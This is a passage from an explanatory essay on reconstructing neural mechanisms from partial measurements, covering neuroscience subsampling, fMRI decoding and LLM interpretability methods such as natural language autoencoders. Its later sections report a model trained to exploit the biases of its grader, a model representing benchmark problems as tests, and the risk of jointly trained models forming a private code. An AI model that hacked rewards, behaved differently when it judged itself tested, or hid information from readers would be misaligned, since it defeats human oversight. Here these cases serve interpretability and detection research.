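where K is the number of task parameters, L is the range of each, λ is the distance over which activity stays similar, and C is a known constant. With C = 2/π, ranges of 600 milliseconds and 2π radians, and similarity over 126 milliseconds and 1.82 radians, the NTC is 10.5. They prove that the dimensionality of the activity can't exceed either the NTC or the number of recorded neurons.

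Dimensionality here means the participation ratio, (Σμ)²/Σμ², where the μ are the variances along the principal directions. For variances of 9 and 1 it is 100/82, or 1.22, because one direction has most of the variance. The monkey's 109 recorded neurons had a dimensionality of 7.1. Discarding up to two-thirds of them hardly changed the dimensionality of the activity at a fixed time or direction. If the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones, recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the motor cortex would not raise the dimensionality from 7.1 to more than 10.5. A second monkey had 42 recorded neurons, a dimensionality of 4.6 and an NTC of 8.6.

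Low dimensionality is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is simple, since an easy task would also produce low dimensionality in a complicated circuit. The same is presumably true of a language model tested on a few hundred similar prompts.

Knowing the number of dimensions doesn't give the shape of the surface. For that, Gao and colleagues use the results on random measurements of manifolds from the section on compressed sensing. If the surface has no special alignment with the axes of single neurons, then recording M random neurons is as good as taking M random weighted sums of all N neurons. Distances between points on the surface then keep their proportions to within a fraction ε, with high probability, if M is at least about

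(K/ε²) · (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. Going from a million neurons to a billion multiplies log N by only 1.5. Halving the permitted error, by contrast, quadruples the number of neurons needed. (Gao and Ganguli's earlier summary of the theory had 1/ε in place of 1/ε², which would only double it.)

The assumption about alignment is essential. Suppose two inputs produce different activity in a network of 1,000 units, and we record 50 of the units, chosen at random. If the differences are spread over all the units like draws from a normal distribution, we can estimate the distance between the two patterns to within about 10 per cent. But if the whole difference is in one unit, there is a 95 per cent chance that we did not record that unit, and the two patterns will look identical.

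A theory of this kind also can't show from the recorded neurons alone that the unrecorded ones resemble them. Gao and Ganguli report that the monkey data confirmed the predicted relation between the number of neurons and the logarithm of the NTC. But the test used the activity of all the recorded neurons as its reference, so it shows only that part of the sample can represent the whole sample, and doesn't establish that it can represent the motor cortex.

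How researchers choose the units also affects what they can learn. In *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022) simulated cascades of activity spreading across a square grid. Random sampling roughly preserved the distribution of cascade sizes, but recording every unit inside a small window added false peaks at certain sizes. The second kind of sample is common because electrodes and microscopes often record neighbouring cells.

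Noise adds a further requirement, particularly if each situation occurs only once and averaging is impossible. For activity near a K-dimensional subspace, Gao and Ganguli find that M neurons and P observations are roughly sufficient if both exceed K and

SNR · √(MP) > K,

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. With K = 20 and an SNR of 0.1, for example, 200 neurons and just over 200 observations would do, and so would 100 neurons and just over 400 observations. The size of the whole circuit doesn't appear in the condition.

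### Many small recordings of one network

In *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019) tested partial recording on two networks that classify handwritten digits. One had four hidden layers of 128 units each, and the other had seven hidden layers of 128 to 512 units. In each simulated recording, they observed all ten output units and a random subset of one hidden layer. They typically made ten recordings with different subsets, replaced every missing value with that unit's average, and trained a new network to predict the outputs from the hidden layer.

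Recording about 20 per cent of the layer at a time gave predictions nearly as accurate as recording the whole layer. Each comparison used about the same total amount of data, so recordings of fewer units covered more inputs. A single small subset was not enough, but switching among many small subsets largely made up for their size. Adding noise as strong as the random variation in the firing of real neurons had little effect.

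The figure of 20 per cent can mislead, though, because ten random subsets of 26 units out of 128 will together include about 90 per cent of the layer. The experiment therefore shows that the units need not all be recorded at the same moment, but it is much weaker evidence about units that are never recorded. When Arani and colleagues predicted a monkey's hand movements from up to 172 neurons, accuracy was still rising at the largest sample. They also warn that handwritten digits are an unusually simple task.

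Arani and colleagues defined understanding as accurately predicting the outputs from a hidden layer, so they aimed to find a function rather than an algorithm.

### Blurred recordings

A recording may cover many units but give only their combined activity. Mixing the signals of a few units does not do much harm. One electrode often picks up several neurons, and separating their signals, called spike sorting, is laborious. Trautmann, Stavisky and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate estimation of neural population dynamics without spike sorting*, reanalysed three earlier studies without this step and reached similar conclusions. The theory of random measurements gives a reason to expect this, because a sum of a few neurons' activity is also a linear measurement.

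Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) combines signals from far more neurons, with roughly a million in each voxel, the smallest volume it distinguishes. It detects changes in blood oxygen that peak five or six seconds after the neural activity. If two neurons in a voxel have activities of 3 and 5 for one picture and 6 and 2 for another, the total is 8 both times. Yet researchers find that scans for a robin and a sparrow are more alike than scans for a robin and a car. In *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, Guest and Love ask what must be true of the brain for fMRI to detect such similarities.

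Their first condition is that differences in activity survive the summation, as they do when neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. The second is functional smoothness, meaning that similar stimuli produce similar patterns of activity. A code can contain all the information about a stimulus and still violate the second condition. Take stimuli with two properties a and b, each +1 or −1, and represent each stimulus by the four numbers (1, a, b, ab):

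| a | b | Code |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

The dot product of any two different rows is zero, so two stimuli that share a property look no more alike than two that share nothing. Comparing similarities would find no structure, although a probe could read *a* perfectly from the second number. Comparisons of brain scans do find structure, so Guest and Love conclude that the brain can't rely only on codes like this one. Their argument doesn't rule out finer codes that fMRI misses, existing alongside the smooth ones.

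They then measured functional smoothness in artificial networks, as the correlation between how similar inputs are and how similar the resulting activations are. In networks with random weights, this correlation was 0.86 after one layer and 0.22 after eight. They also showed 40 photographs to Inception-v3, a trained image classifier. In a middle layer, the activations for lions were more similar to those for robins than to those for guitars. In a late layer, photographs from the same category still produced similar activations, but those for mopeds were no more similar to those for sports cars than to those for robins. So a blurred or similarity-based measurement may work well on early layers and fail on late ones, even though the late layers contain the information the network needs to name the object.

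### Two circuits that look the same

Recovering the shape of the activity is a more modest goal than recovering the mechanism that produces it. To study the mechanism, researchers often train a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other, to reproduce a recording, and then analyse the trained network as a stand-in for the brain circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this procedure on simulated circuits with known mechanisms in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*.

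Their first test used two integrators, circuits that keep a running total of an input. Both follow the equation

τ · dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu,

where z is the activity, u the input, b the input weights and J the matrix of connections. Without connections, activity dies away with time constant τ. A connection pattern with eigenvalue λ feeds back into itself and lasts for τ/(1 − λ) instead, which is 100τ for λ = 0.99.

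The line attractor has one activity pattern with an eigenvalue of 1, so its activity stays wherever the input has pushed it along a line. The feedforward chain's eigenvalues are all zero. Each activity pattern in the chain excites the next and then dies away within about τ, so a chain of D patterns can hold a value for roughly Dτ. Each pattern may involve many neurons, so the chain may not be visible in any single recording.

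Qian and colleagues recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear surrogate with five hidden variables to each recording. Both surrogates reproduced the recorded activity very closely. To classify them, the researchers used the "line attractor score" from an earlier study, which is log₂ of the slowest time constant divided by the second slowest. That study counted anything above 1 as an approximate line attractor. Both surrogates scored above 6, meaning that their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next, so the method wrongly classified the chain as an approximate line attractor.

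A chain of five patterns can hold a value for only about 5τ. A surrogate with five variables therefore needs an eigenvalue close to 1 to match a recording with a much longer memory, regardless of how the real circuit works.

A formula makes the error easier to follow. If random noise drives the circuit and the recording is very long, the fitted connection matrix is

Â = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ + ρI)⁻¹.

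B is the true connection matrix, S is the covariance of all the units' activity, P selects the recorded units, and ρ is a penalty on large weights. The estimate Â comes from regressing the input that each recorded unit receives on the activity of the recorded units. If we record every unit and let ρ shrink to zero, Â equals B. If we record only some units, the fit attributes input from unrecorded units to the recorded units whose activity is correlated with theirs.

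Suppose we record only the last unit of a chain. Its input comes from the previous unit, which we can't see, so the formula attributes that input to the recorded unit itself. The results for ρ = 0 are as follows.

| Units in the chain | True self-excitation | Fitted self-excitation | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | τ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.5τ |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 3.5τ |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 | 11.3τ |
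| 1,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 35.7τ |

Qian and colleagues prove the general case. As the chain grows while the number of recorded units at its end stays fixed, the fit recovers the true links between those units but adds a false self-connection of strength 1 to the unit whose input isn't recorded. A longer recording wouldn't remove this error, because the formula already assumes an infinitely long one.

Partial recordings correctly revealed real line attractors. For circuits with symmetric connections, partial recording never makes the slowest time constant look longer than it is, and a nearly perfect line attractor remains recognisable even from a small sample of units. In these settings, a negative result for a line attractor is therefore better evidence than a positive one.

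False attractors also appeared with circuits other than chains and with other fitting methods. Circuits whose connection matrix had rank 2 or 3 and only zero eigenvalues gave surrogates with a false line or plane of slow activity. In nonlinear circuits, four different fitting methods all produced the wrong kind of dynamics when 5 or 10 per cent of the units were recorded, including steady oscillations that the real circuit didn't have. Adding units to the surrogate to represent the unrecorded ones did not remove the problem. Researchers usually prefer the smallest model that explains most of the variance. For the two integrators, this rule would have allowed at most two variables, which makes a long chain even harder to represent.

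This is compatible with the optimistic theory that the shape of the activity can be recovered accurately, because the two integrators' activity can have nearly the same shape but move along it by different rules. Levina and colleagues describe a classical theorem that the history of a single unit can be enough to reconstruct the attractor of a noiseless chaotic system. However, Qian and colleagues found that methods based on such histories also failed to distinguish the two integrators.

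Predicting slow dynamics may also take far more neurons than reading out a current state. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, analyse a simple model with two stable states, in which the error in the estimated growth rate is proportional to

(time scale of the computation) / √(number of recorded neurons),

as long as the recorded neurons are a small share of the total. Moving from a computation that lasts 10 milliseconds to one that lasts a second would then take 10,000 times as many neurons for the same error. They suggest that thousands of neurons may be enough to decode what a circuit represents at one moment, while predicting its activity over seconds may require millions.

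### Hidden states without the right dynamics

Even a model that recovers the hidden variables of a system may have the wrong rules for how they change. A well-understood case comes from single neurons. Around 1950 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the electrical pulses of a squid's nerve fibre with three variables they could not observe, n, m and h, which describe how far certain gates in the membrane are open. Each gate x relaxes towards a level that depends on the voltage V:

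dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τₓ(V).

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, simulated 2,600 experiments with these equations and trained models on the currents and voltages alone. After training, they fitted a simple map from each model's internal state and the voltage to the true gates. Prediction error dropped sharply and became consistent across training runs once the models had three internal variables, the same as the number of gates. With three variables, the map explained 99.5 per cent of the variance of the gates on average for new recordings of a familiar type. This fell to 38 per cent for unfamiliar patterns of stimulation, and it took six variables to reach 84 per cent.

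In the most revealing test, the experimenter held the voltage at chosen values. Zang and colleagues decoded the fast gate m and used the model's equations to calculate how quickly the decoded m should be changing.

| Internal variables | Variance of m explained by voltage alone | By voltage and internal state | Variance of the rate of change of m explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.6% | 99.2% | 27% |
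| 5 | 97.6% | 99.4% | 30% |
| 6 | 97.6% | 99.4% | 11% |

All the figures come from the same data points. The first column of percentages also shows that a score of 99 per cent means little here, because the voltage the experimenter imposed almost determines m by itself.

The test can be passed, since the rate of change scored 97 per cent or more when Zang and colleagues replaced the learned variables with known, reversible transformations of the true ones. Part of the reason the learned variables did worse is that a small error in a fast variable produces a large error in its rate of change. If the decoded value is off by 0.01, the true equations give a rate that is off by 0.1 per millisecond for a gate with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, but by only 0.002 per millisecond for one with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The learned equations add another error, which can cancel the first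 or add to it, so two models with nearly identical scores for the gates can differ greatly in their dynamics.

These results come from simulated data and particular kinds of model, but the gap appeared in several architectures, including one that predicted the recordings better than the models in the table.

### What perturbations and wiring add

Disturbing a circuit can distinguish mechanisms that look the same in recordings of its normal activity. If we push the activity pattern that holds the total in each integrator, the change remains in a perfect line attractor. In the chain, that pattern is the last one and excites nothing, so less than 1 per cent of the change is left after 5τ. Qian and colleagues regard direct perturbation as the obvious way to confirm an attractor, but leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target the push. Exciting a few arbitrary neurons would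 disturb many patterns at once.

O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues used light to disturb neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. Surrogate models with unrestricted connections did not readily predict the response, but surrogates restricted to low-rank connections captured the activity's quick return to its usual subspace. Assuming low-rank connections helped in this case, and the disturbance made it possible to test that assumption.

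The Hodgkin–Huxley study has a similar result. Zang and colleagues compared two versions of a method that searches for simple equations, one of which received the experimenter's commands as an input. Under new conditions, both versions explained about 74 per cent of the variance in the gates. For the rate of change at imposed voltages, the version with the commands explained 63 per cent of the variance, while the other did worse than a constant guess.

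A wiring diagram, or connectome, lists the connections between neurons, which provides another source of constraints. Gao and Ganguli noted in 2015 that some experiments could already measure both the connections and the activity of the same neurons. In the chain with one recorded unit, knowing that the unit has no connection to itself would rule out the false fit.

A list of connections may not be enough when each pattern involves many neurons. Compare two circuits of two neurons, where each row gives the connections into one neuron:

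J₁ = [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] and J₂ = [0.5, 0.5; −0.5, −0.5].

In both circuits, each neuron connects to itself and to the other, and all the connections are equally strong. But J₁ has eigenvalues 1 and 0 and is a line attractor. J₂ has only zero eigenvalues and is a two-step chain, in which shared activity excites a difference between the neurons and the chain ends there. A diagram that also showed which connections excite and which inhibit would be enough to tell the circuits apart.

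If all four connections are excitatory and the task requires the circuit to hold a value for much longer than 2τ, the circuit must have an eigenvalue close to 1, so it can't be a chain. In this small example, the wiring and the task together therefore determine the kind of mechanism without any recording, but they don't determine the connection strengths. The matrix [0.8, 0.2; 0.2, 0.8] has the same excitatory connections as J₁ and holds the same shared activity indefinitely, but a difference between its two neurons lasts for 2.5τ instead of τ. We could tell the two circuits apart by pushing the neurons in opposite directions and timing how long the difference takes to decay.

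## How much of a reconstruction comes from the measurement, and how much from the prior?

A wiring diagram adds facts about the particular circuit under study, whereas a generative model trained on other examples can only add what is usual in those examples. Its output may still look far more detailed than the measurement. Reconstructing pictures from brain scans is a good test case for separating the contribution of the measurement from that of the prior, because researchers have the original picture and can vary how much of the scan the method receives.

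### Fifty numbers from a brain scan

In these studies, a person looks at photographs in an fMRI scanner. A regression converts the activity of about 14,000 voxels in the visual areas into codes, from which an image generator produces a picture. The best pictures closely resemble the photograph. To measure how much of the scan such methods use, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, added a bottleneck, a linear map that compresses the scan to L numbers before the rest of the method receives it. For each value of L, they trained this map together with the regression so that it could find the most useful weighted sums of voxels. They then compared picture quality across values of L.

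Picture quality alone is hard to interpret, because the generator produces realistic pictures whatever input it receives. Mayo and colleagues therefore measured a floor, by replacing the scans with random numbers and training the method as before, and a ceiling, by giving the generator the correct codes for each photograph, as if the decoding had been perfect. The table gives approximate values for a method called BrainDiffuser.

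| Similarity to the photograph | Floor (random numbers) | Ceiling (correct codes) | Share of original score kept with L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

DreamSim and CLIP use neural networks to compare the content of two pictures, while SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark. A CLIP score of 0.68 is only halfway between the floor and the ceiling, which is worse than the raw number may suggest. Percentages of a raw score can also mislead, because the floor is well above zero. Suppose the full method scored 0.80 on CLIP, the method narrowed to 50 numbers scored 0.76, and random numbers scored 0.48. The narrowed method would keep 95 per cent of the full score, but random numbers would keep 60 per cent. The scan would add 0.32 to the floor, and the 50 numbers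 would supply 0.28 of that, or 88 per cent.

The method didn't make full use of the 50 numbers. About 16 principal components accounted for 95 per cent of their variance, compared with 2,257 for the scans. Brightness, contrast and edge strength were nearly as easy to decode from a few numbers as from many, while the type of object in the picture kept getting easier to decode as more numbers were used.

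The experiment undermines the inference that better pictures mean better decoding, because a new generator could improve the pictures while using the same 50 numbers, or fewer. It doesn't show that a scanner with 50 voxels would be enough, since each of the 50 numbers combines many voxels. The scans may also contain more information about the photograph, which another method might extract.

The prior's contribution is even clearer in a method that reconstructs language, which uses a language model to propose words and keeps those that best fit the scan. In one example, the person in the scanner heard about a woman who had moved to Florida and had a job washing dogs. With L = 1, the method produced a fluent story about someone crying in a bathroom. With the whole scan, about 90,000 numbers, it produced an equally fluent passage about a woman with a degree in psychology. The original mentioned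 college, so the scan may have contributed something, but the fluency came from the language model. Even the full method scored close to its floor, which makes the curve for language hard to interpret.

### From an activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic used text as the bottleneck between two models. The verbaliser, a copy of the language model under study, receives one activation in place of a word's vector and writes a text of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's lower layers, receives only that text and has to reproduce the activation.

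Training aims to minimise the difference between the reconstruction ĥ and the original activation h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement because gradients can't pass through its choice of words. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the texts with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

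Training from plain copies of the model was unstable, and the verbaliser wrote nonsense. Both copies therefore begin with a warm start, training on texts that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote about the passage leading up to each activation. Claude's task was to describe what a language model would need to attend to to predict the next words. These descriptions are guesses, so the method starts with a prior about what explanations look like.

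The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Suppose the activations are (3a, 2b), where a and b are independent properties that each equal +1 or −1 equally often. The mean is (0, 0), and every activation has a squared distance of 9 + 4 = 13 from it. If the text mentions a but never b, the best reconstruction is (3a, 0). Its squared error is 4, so the FVE is 1 − 4/13, or 0.69.

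The warm start typically gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 had similar scores throughout training. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower, but it did best on four of five tests of how informative the texts were. The models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but this result is one reason not to rank autoencoders by FVE alone.

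### True themes and invented details

The texts contain information about the activations. Scores rose during training on all five tests, though sometimes only slightly. The tests asked for things that can be inferred from the context, such as a user's occupation. The Opus autoencoder's score on a classification test rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model given the whole input would probably do well on all these tests, so they don't show that the method finds anything an ordinary reader would miss.

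A better example comes from a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the verbaliser's texts referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This discovery is strong evidence because it didn't depend on the autoencoder being right.

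Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model can't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B did better given the verbaliser's texts about a few activations than given the document itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the documents alone, so a capable reader could find the information there. The verbaliser had only the activations, so they must have carried some of that information.

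Many of the specific claims are false, however. For a passage on Korean history, the Opus autoencoder named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims like this against the input and found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the texts for neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. They then deleted single claims and reconstructed the activation again. On average, deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

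The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the FVE rose. This could happen if a wrong detail still points to the right region of activation space. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may help the reconstructor nearly as much as naming the right one. Researchers can catch such errors in claims about the input by checking them against the input. They have no comparable record of the model's reasoning, and the two kinds of claim may not be equally reliable.

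### What a score of 0.7 leaves open

In the example with a and b, the reconstruction (a, 2b) also has a squared error of 4 and an FVE of 0.69. It shrinks the first coordinate but preserves the sign of both, so a later layer could recover either property perfectly. The reconstruction (3a, 0) has the same score but loses b completely. If the model's next word depends on b, everything relevant to that word is in the missing 31 per cent of the variance.

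A reconstruction can have a respectable score and still lack what is needed to control the model's behaviour, as an experiment with a rhyme shows. Opus 4.6 tended to finish a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the verbaliser's text for the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half of the time, which is evidence that this direction affects the rhyme. But when they replaced the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement did work in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes. In Opus 4.6, the relevant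 information may have been in another layer or at other tokens.

A text may also carry information that its reader doesn't see. The two models train together, so they could develop a private code, such as using paragraph order to signal the subject. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the gap didn't grow with training, so most of the useful information doesn't depend on exact wording or order.

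These tests wouldn't detect a code in which one meaning consistently stands for another. If the verbaliser always described recipes as texts about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to produce a recipe activation from a description of dogs, and translating that description into French would make no difference. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a more suitable control, comparing the score of the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser to that of an independent one. An independent reconstructor that had learned from accurate descriptions would produce a dog activation from the same description and score poorly.

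In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a text can do this while describing the activation wrongly. Chalnev's results with a similar, independently developed method support this distinction. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Choosing among 1,000 candidates takes only about ten bits of information, which an arbitrary serial number could supply without describing the activation.

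Bazzani and Mossing found that training for reconstruction can make the texts less useful. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the texts became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or to reveal a book's period, although reconstruction kept improving. A text has limited room, so details that reduce the reconstruction error may displace details an investigator wants. Rewarding true claims in a short final phase made the texts more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague, presumably because vague claims are rarely false.

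### Starting from false explanations

If the warm start supplies a prior, changing the warm start should show how much of the final text depends on that prior. Independent researchers ran this test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's published code and a fifth of the usual documents. Their control autoencoder, which had an ordinary warm start, reached an FVE of 0.70.

They first added the same sentence, a demand for the destruction of Carthage, to every warm-start text. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that never varies can't help distinguish one activation from another, and it takes up room. In a harder version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. The share of texts mentioning the city fell to 9 per cent after 100 steps and 0.6 per cent after 200.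 Training on reconstruction can therefore remove a bias that doesn't vary usefully with the activation.

The most informative test used warm-start texts in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the claims in the verbaliser's texts against 1,000 new passages.

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
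|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstruct activations almost equally well, as measured by FVE, but one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other. Training also raised the ordinary autoencoder's FVE while making its claims less accurate, so FVE alone doesn't show how accurate the claims are.

One likely explanation is that a small true part of each text accounted for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude invented everything else, it nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and the last token has a large influence on the activation. An autoencoder warm-started on only the final paragraph of each description, the one about the last token, reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied systematically with the subject, which would make them the kind of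 code that translation can't detect.

In response to a question afterwards, one of the researchers tried a warm start that used only the last 64 tokens of the passage. Given exactly those tokens, the reconstructor scored 0.81, higher than with any of the explanations. The verbaliser was poor at quoting them, and the round trip scored only 0.19 before reinforcement learning but 0.67 after it. Its texts were loose imitations of the passage, often with the right tone or subject but the wrong details. Three very different styles of text thus gave nearly the same score.

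I think this is strong evidence that the FVE can't establish that an explanation is correct, but weaker evidence about how Anthropic's own autoencoders behave. The experiments used a small model and little data, and even the control made far fewer true claims than the Opus 4.6 autoencoder. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE, 0.61, but 64 per cent of its claims about themes, 28 per cent of its claims about names and 24 per cent of its claims about details were true. "True" here means true of the input, which is only an indirect guide to whether a text describes the model's computation.

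### A prior learned from a billion activations

Other researchers have modelled activations directly, without using words. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion activations from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Training mixes a real activation z₀ with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε,

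and a network learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation towards the noise. To generate a new activation, one starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps the other way until t = 0.

The generated activations closely resemble real ones. Luo and colleagues measured the resemblance with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. For the larger Llama model, the distance between generated and real activations was 5.93, while two separate sets of real activations were only 2.60 apart. Reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder were at a distance of 6.91, although they started from real activations.

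The prior was useful for steering. Steering an activation strongly in one direction often pushes it outside its normal range, and the language model starts to repeat itself. Luo and colleagues mixed the altered activation with noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise, which made the language model's text more fluent at the same steering strength. Single units inside the diffusion model were also good indicators of concepts. Across 113 yes-or-no tasks on the larger model, the best unit averaged an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the language model's own MLP units and 0.76 for a sparse autoencoder's latents.

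In a reconstruction test, replacing activations with the diffusion model's reconstructions raised the language model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder's. But the diffusion model started from an equal mixture of the real activation and noise. When signal and noise have equal variance, each coordinate can carry up to half a bit about the original, so the 4,096 coordinates can carry up to 2,048 bits. The test shows that the prior can remove noise from an activation when every coordinate is available, but not whether it could recover an activation from a few probe readings or fill in unrecorded units.

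That would require searching for activations that are both plausible under the prior and consistent with the readings, as Bora and colleagues did with images. The bounds for generative priors would then apply. The danger is that a reconstruction could score well on a property that was never measured. Suppose that two properties a and b agree in 98 per cent of training examples and that the measurement reveals only a. Guessing that b equals a is wrong by 2 in the remaining 2 per cent of cases, so the average squared error is 0.08 and the FVE for b is 0.92. The errors all fall on the unusual inputs, where b differs from a.

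A prior that returns activations to their normal range could erase the evidence that matters most to an investigator looking for unusual behaviour. Luo and colleagues suggest using a high diffusion loss to flag unusual activations instead. This seems a safer use of the prior because it identifies a mismatch without replacing the measurement.

### Structure that two models share

A prior may also come from another network. The diffusion model that Luo and colleagues trained on the larger Llama model also worked on a version of that model further trained to follow instructions, although the increase in loss grew from 0.051 to 0.086. Those two networks shared most of their training. In 2025, Jha and colleagues went further and translated between the embedding spaces of different text models without paired data. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, and paired data would be the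 same texts embedded by both models. Finding a translation from pairs is a regression problem, but without them there are only two sets of vectors and no record of which vectors match.

A small example shows why this can be possible. Suppose one model places texts A, B and C at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). Another model places the same texts at (1, 1), (1, 4) and (5, 1), but we don't know which text is at which point. In the first model, A is 3 from B and 4 from C, and B is 5 from C. In the second, (1, 1) is 3 from (1, 4) and 4 from (5, 1), and (1, 4) is 5 from (5, 1). If the distances between texts are the same in both models, A must be at (1, 1), B at (1, 4) and C at (5, 1).

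The recovery depends on the assumption about distances, and it also needs the arrangement to be irregular. If the three texts formed an equilateral triangle in both models, all six matchings would fit equally well, and measuring the distances more precisely wouldn't help. If the second model had moved B and C so that their distances from A were exchanged, the method would still find a perfect match, but with B and C swapped. Checking the result against a few texts with known embeddings in both models, kept out of the fitting, would expose the mistake.

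A successful translation between two models is evidence that they arrange texts similarly, but not that they compute the arrangement in the same way. A property that only one model represents also has no counterpart in the other to be matched to.

### Controls that separate signal from prior

The simplest control is to break the link between the measurement and its target. Mayo and colleagues did this by training on random numbers in place of scans. With an autoencoder, one can give the reconstructor a text written about a different activation. In the example with activations (3a, 2b) and texts that mention only a, half of the mismatched texts give the wrong sign for a. The average squared error is 22, and the FVE falls from 0.69 to −0.69. Guessing the mean would score 0, so a mismatched measurement can be worse than none. A large drop in FVE shows that the text was specific to its activation,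 though the dogs-for-recipes code would pass the same test.

One can also replace the activation with another and hold everything else fixed. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this for a method that ranks a list of candidate concepts by how well they match an activation. Because the candidates are fixed, any change in the ranking must come from the activation. If the ranking stayed the same for unrelated activations, it would reflect the method's prior over the candidates.

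Researchers who can't observe a model's true internal state can still change it in a known direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test when its output didn't mention one. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the verbaliser's texts referred to testing less often or equally often in every case. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested also changed the rate in the expected direction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such references on 26 per cent of problems from a popular coding benchmark and on under 1 per cent of real conversations. These comparisons support the method as a relative measure but don't calibrate it, so the true share of those problems that the model represents as tests may not be 26 per cent.

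A stronger control uses a model that researchers have altered. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed biases of the system that scored its answers, partly using documents about an invented Oxford study of those biases. An automated investigator that had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data discovered this motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. With other tools, it succeeded in fewer than 3 per cent.

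That is an improvement on a hard task, but it leaves the source of the information uncertain. The autoencoder's training text contained nothing about the study, but its verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, which had already been trained on the invented documents. When a text mentioned the study, the reference could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights. Either source is good enough for an investigator who only wants to find the motive. To establish what the activation contained, one could give the same verbaliser activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned the study, its weights must have supplied the reference.

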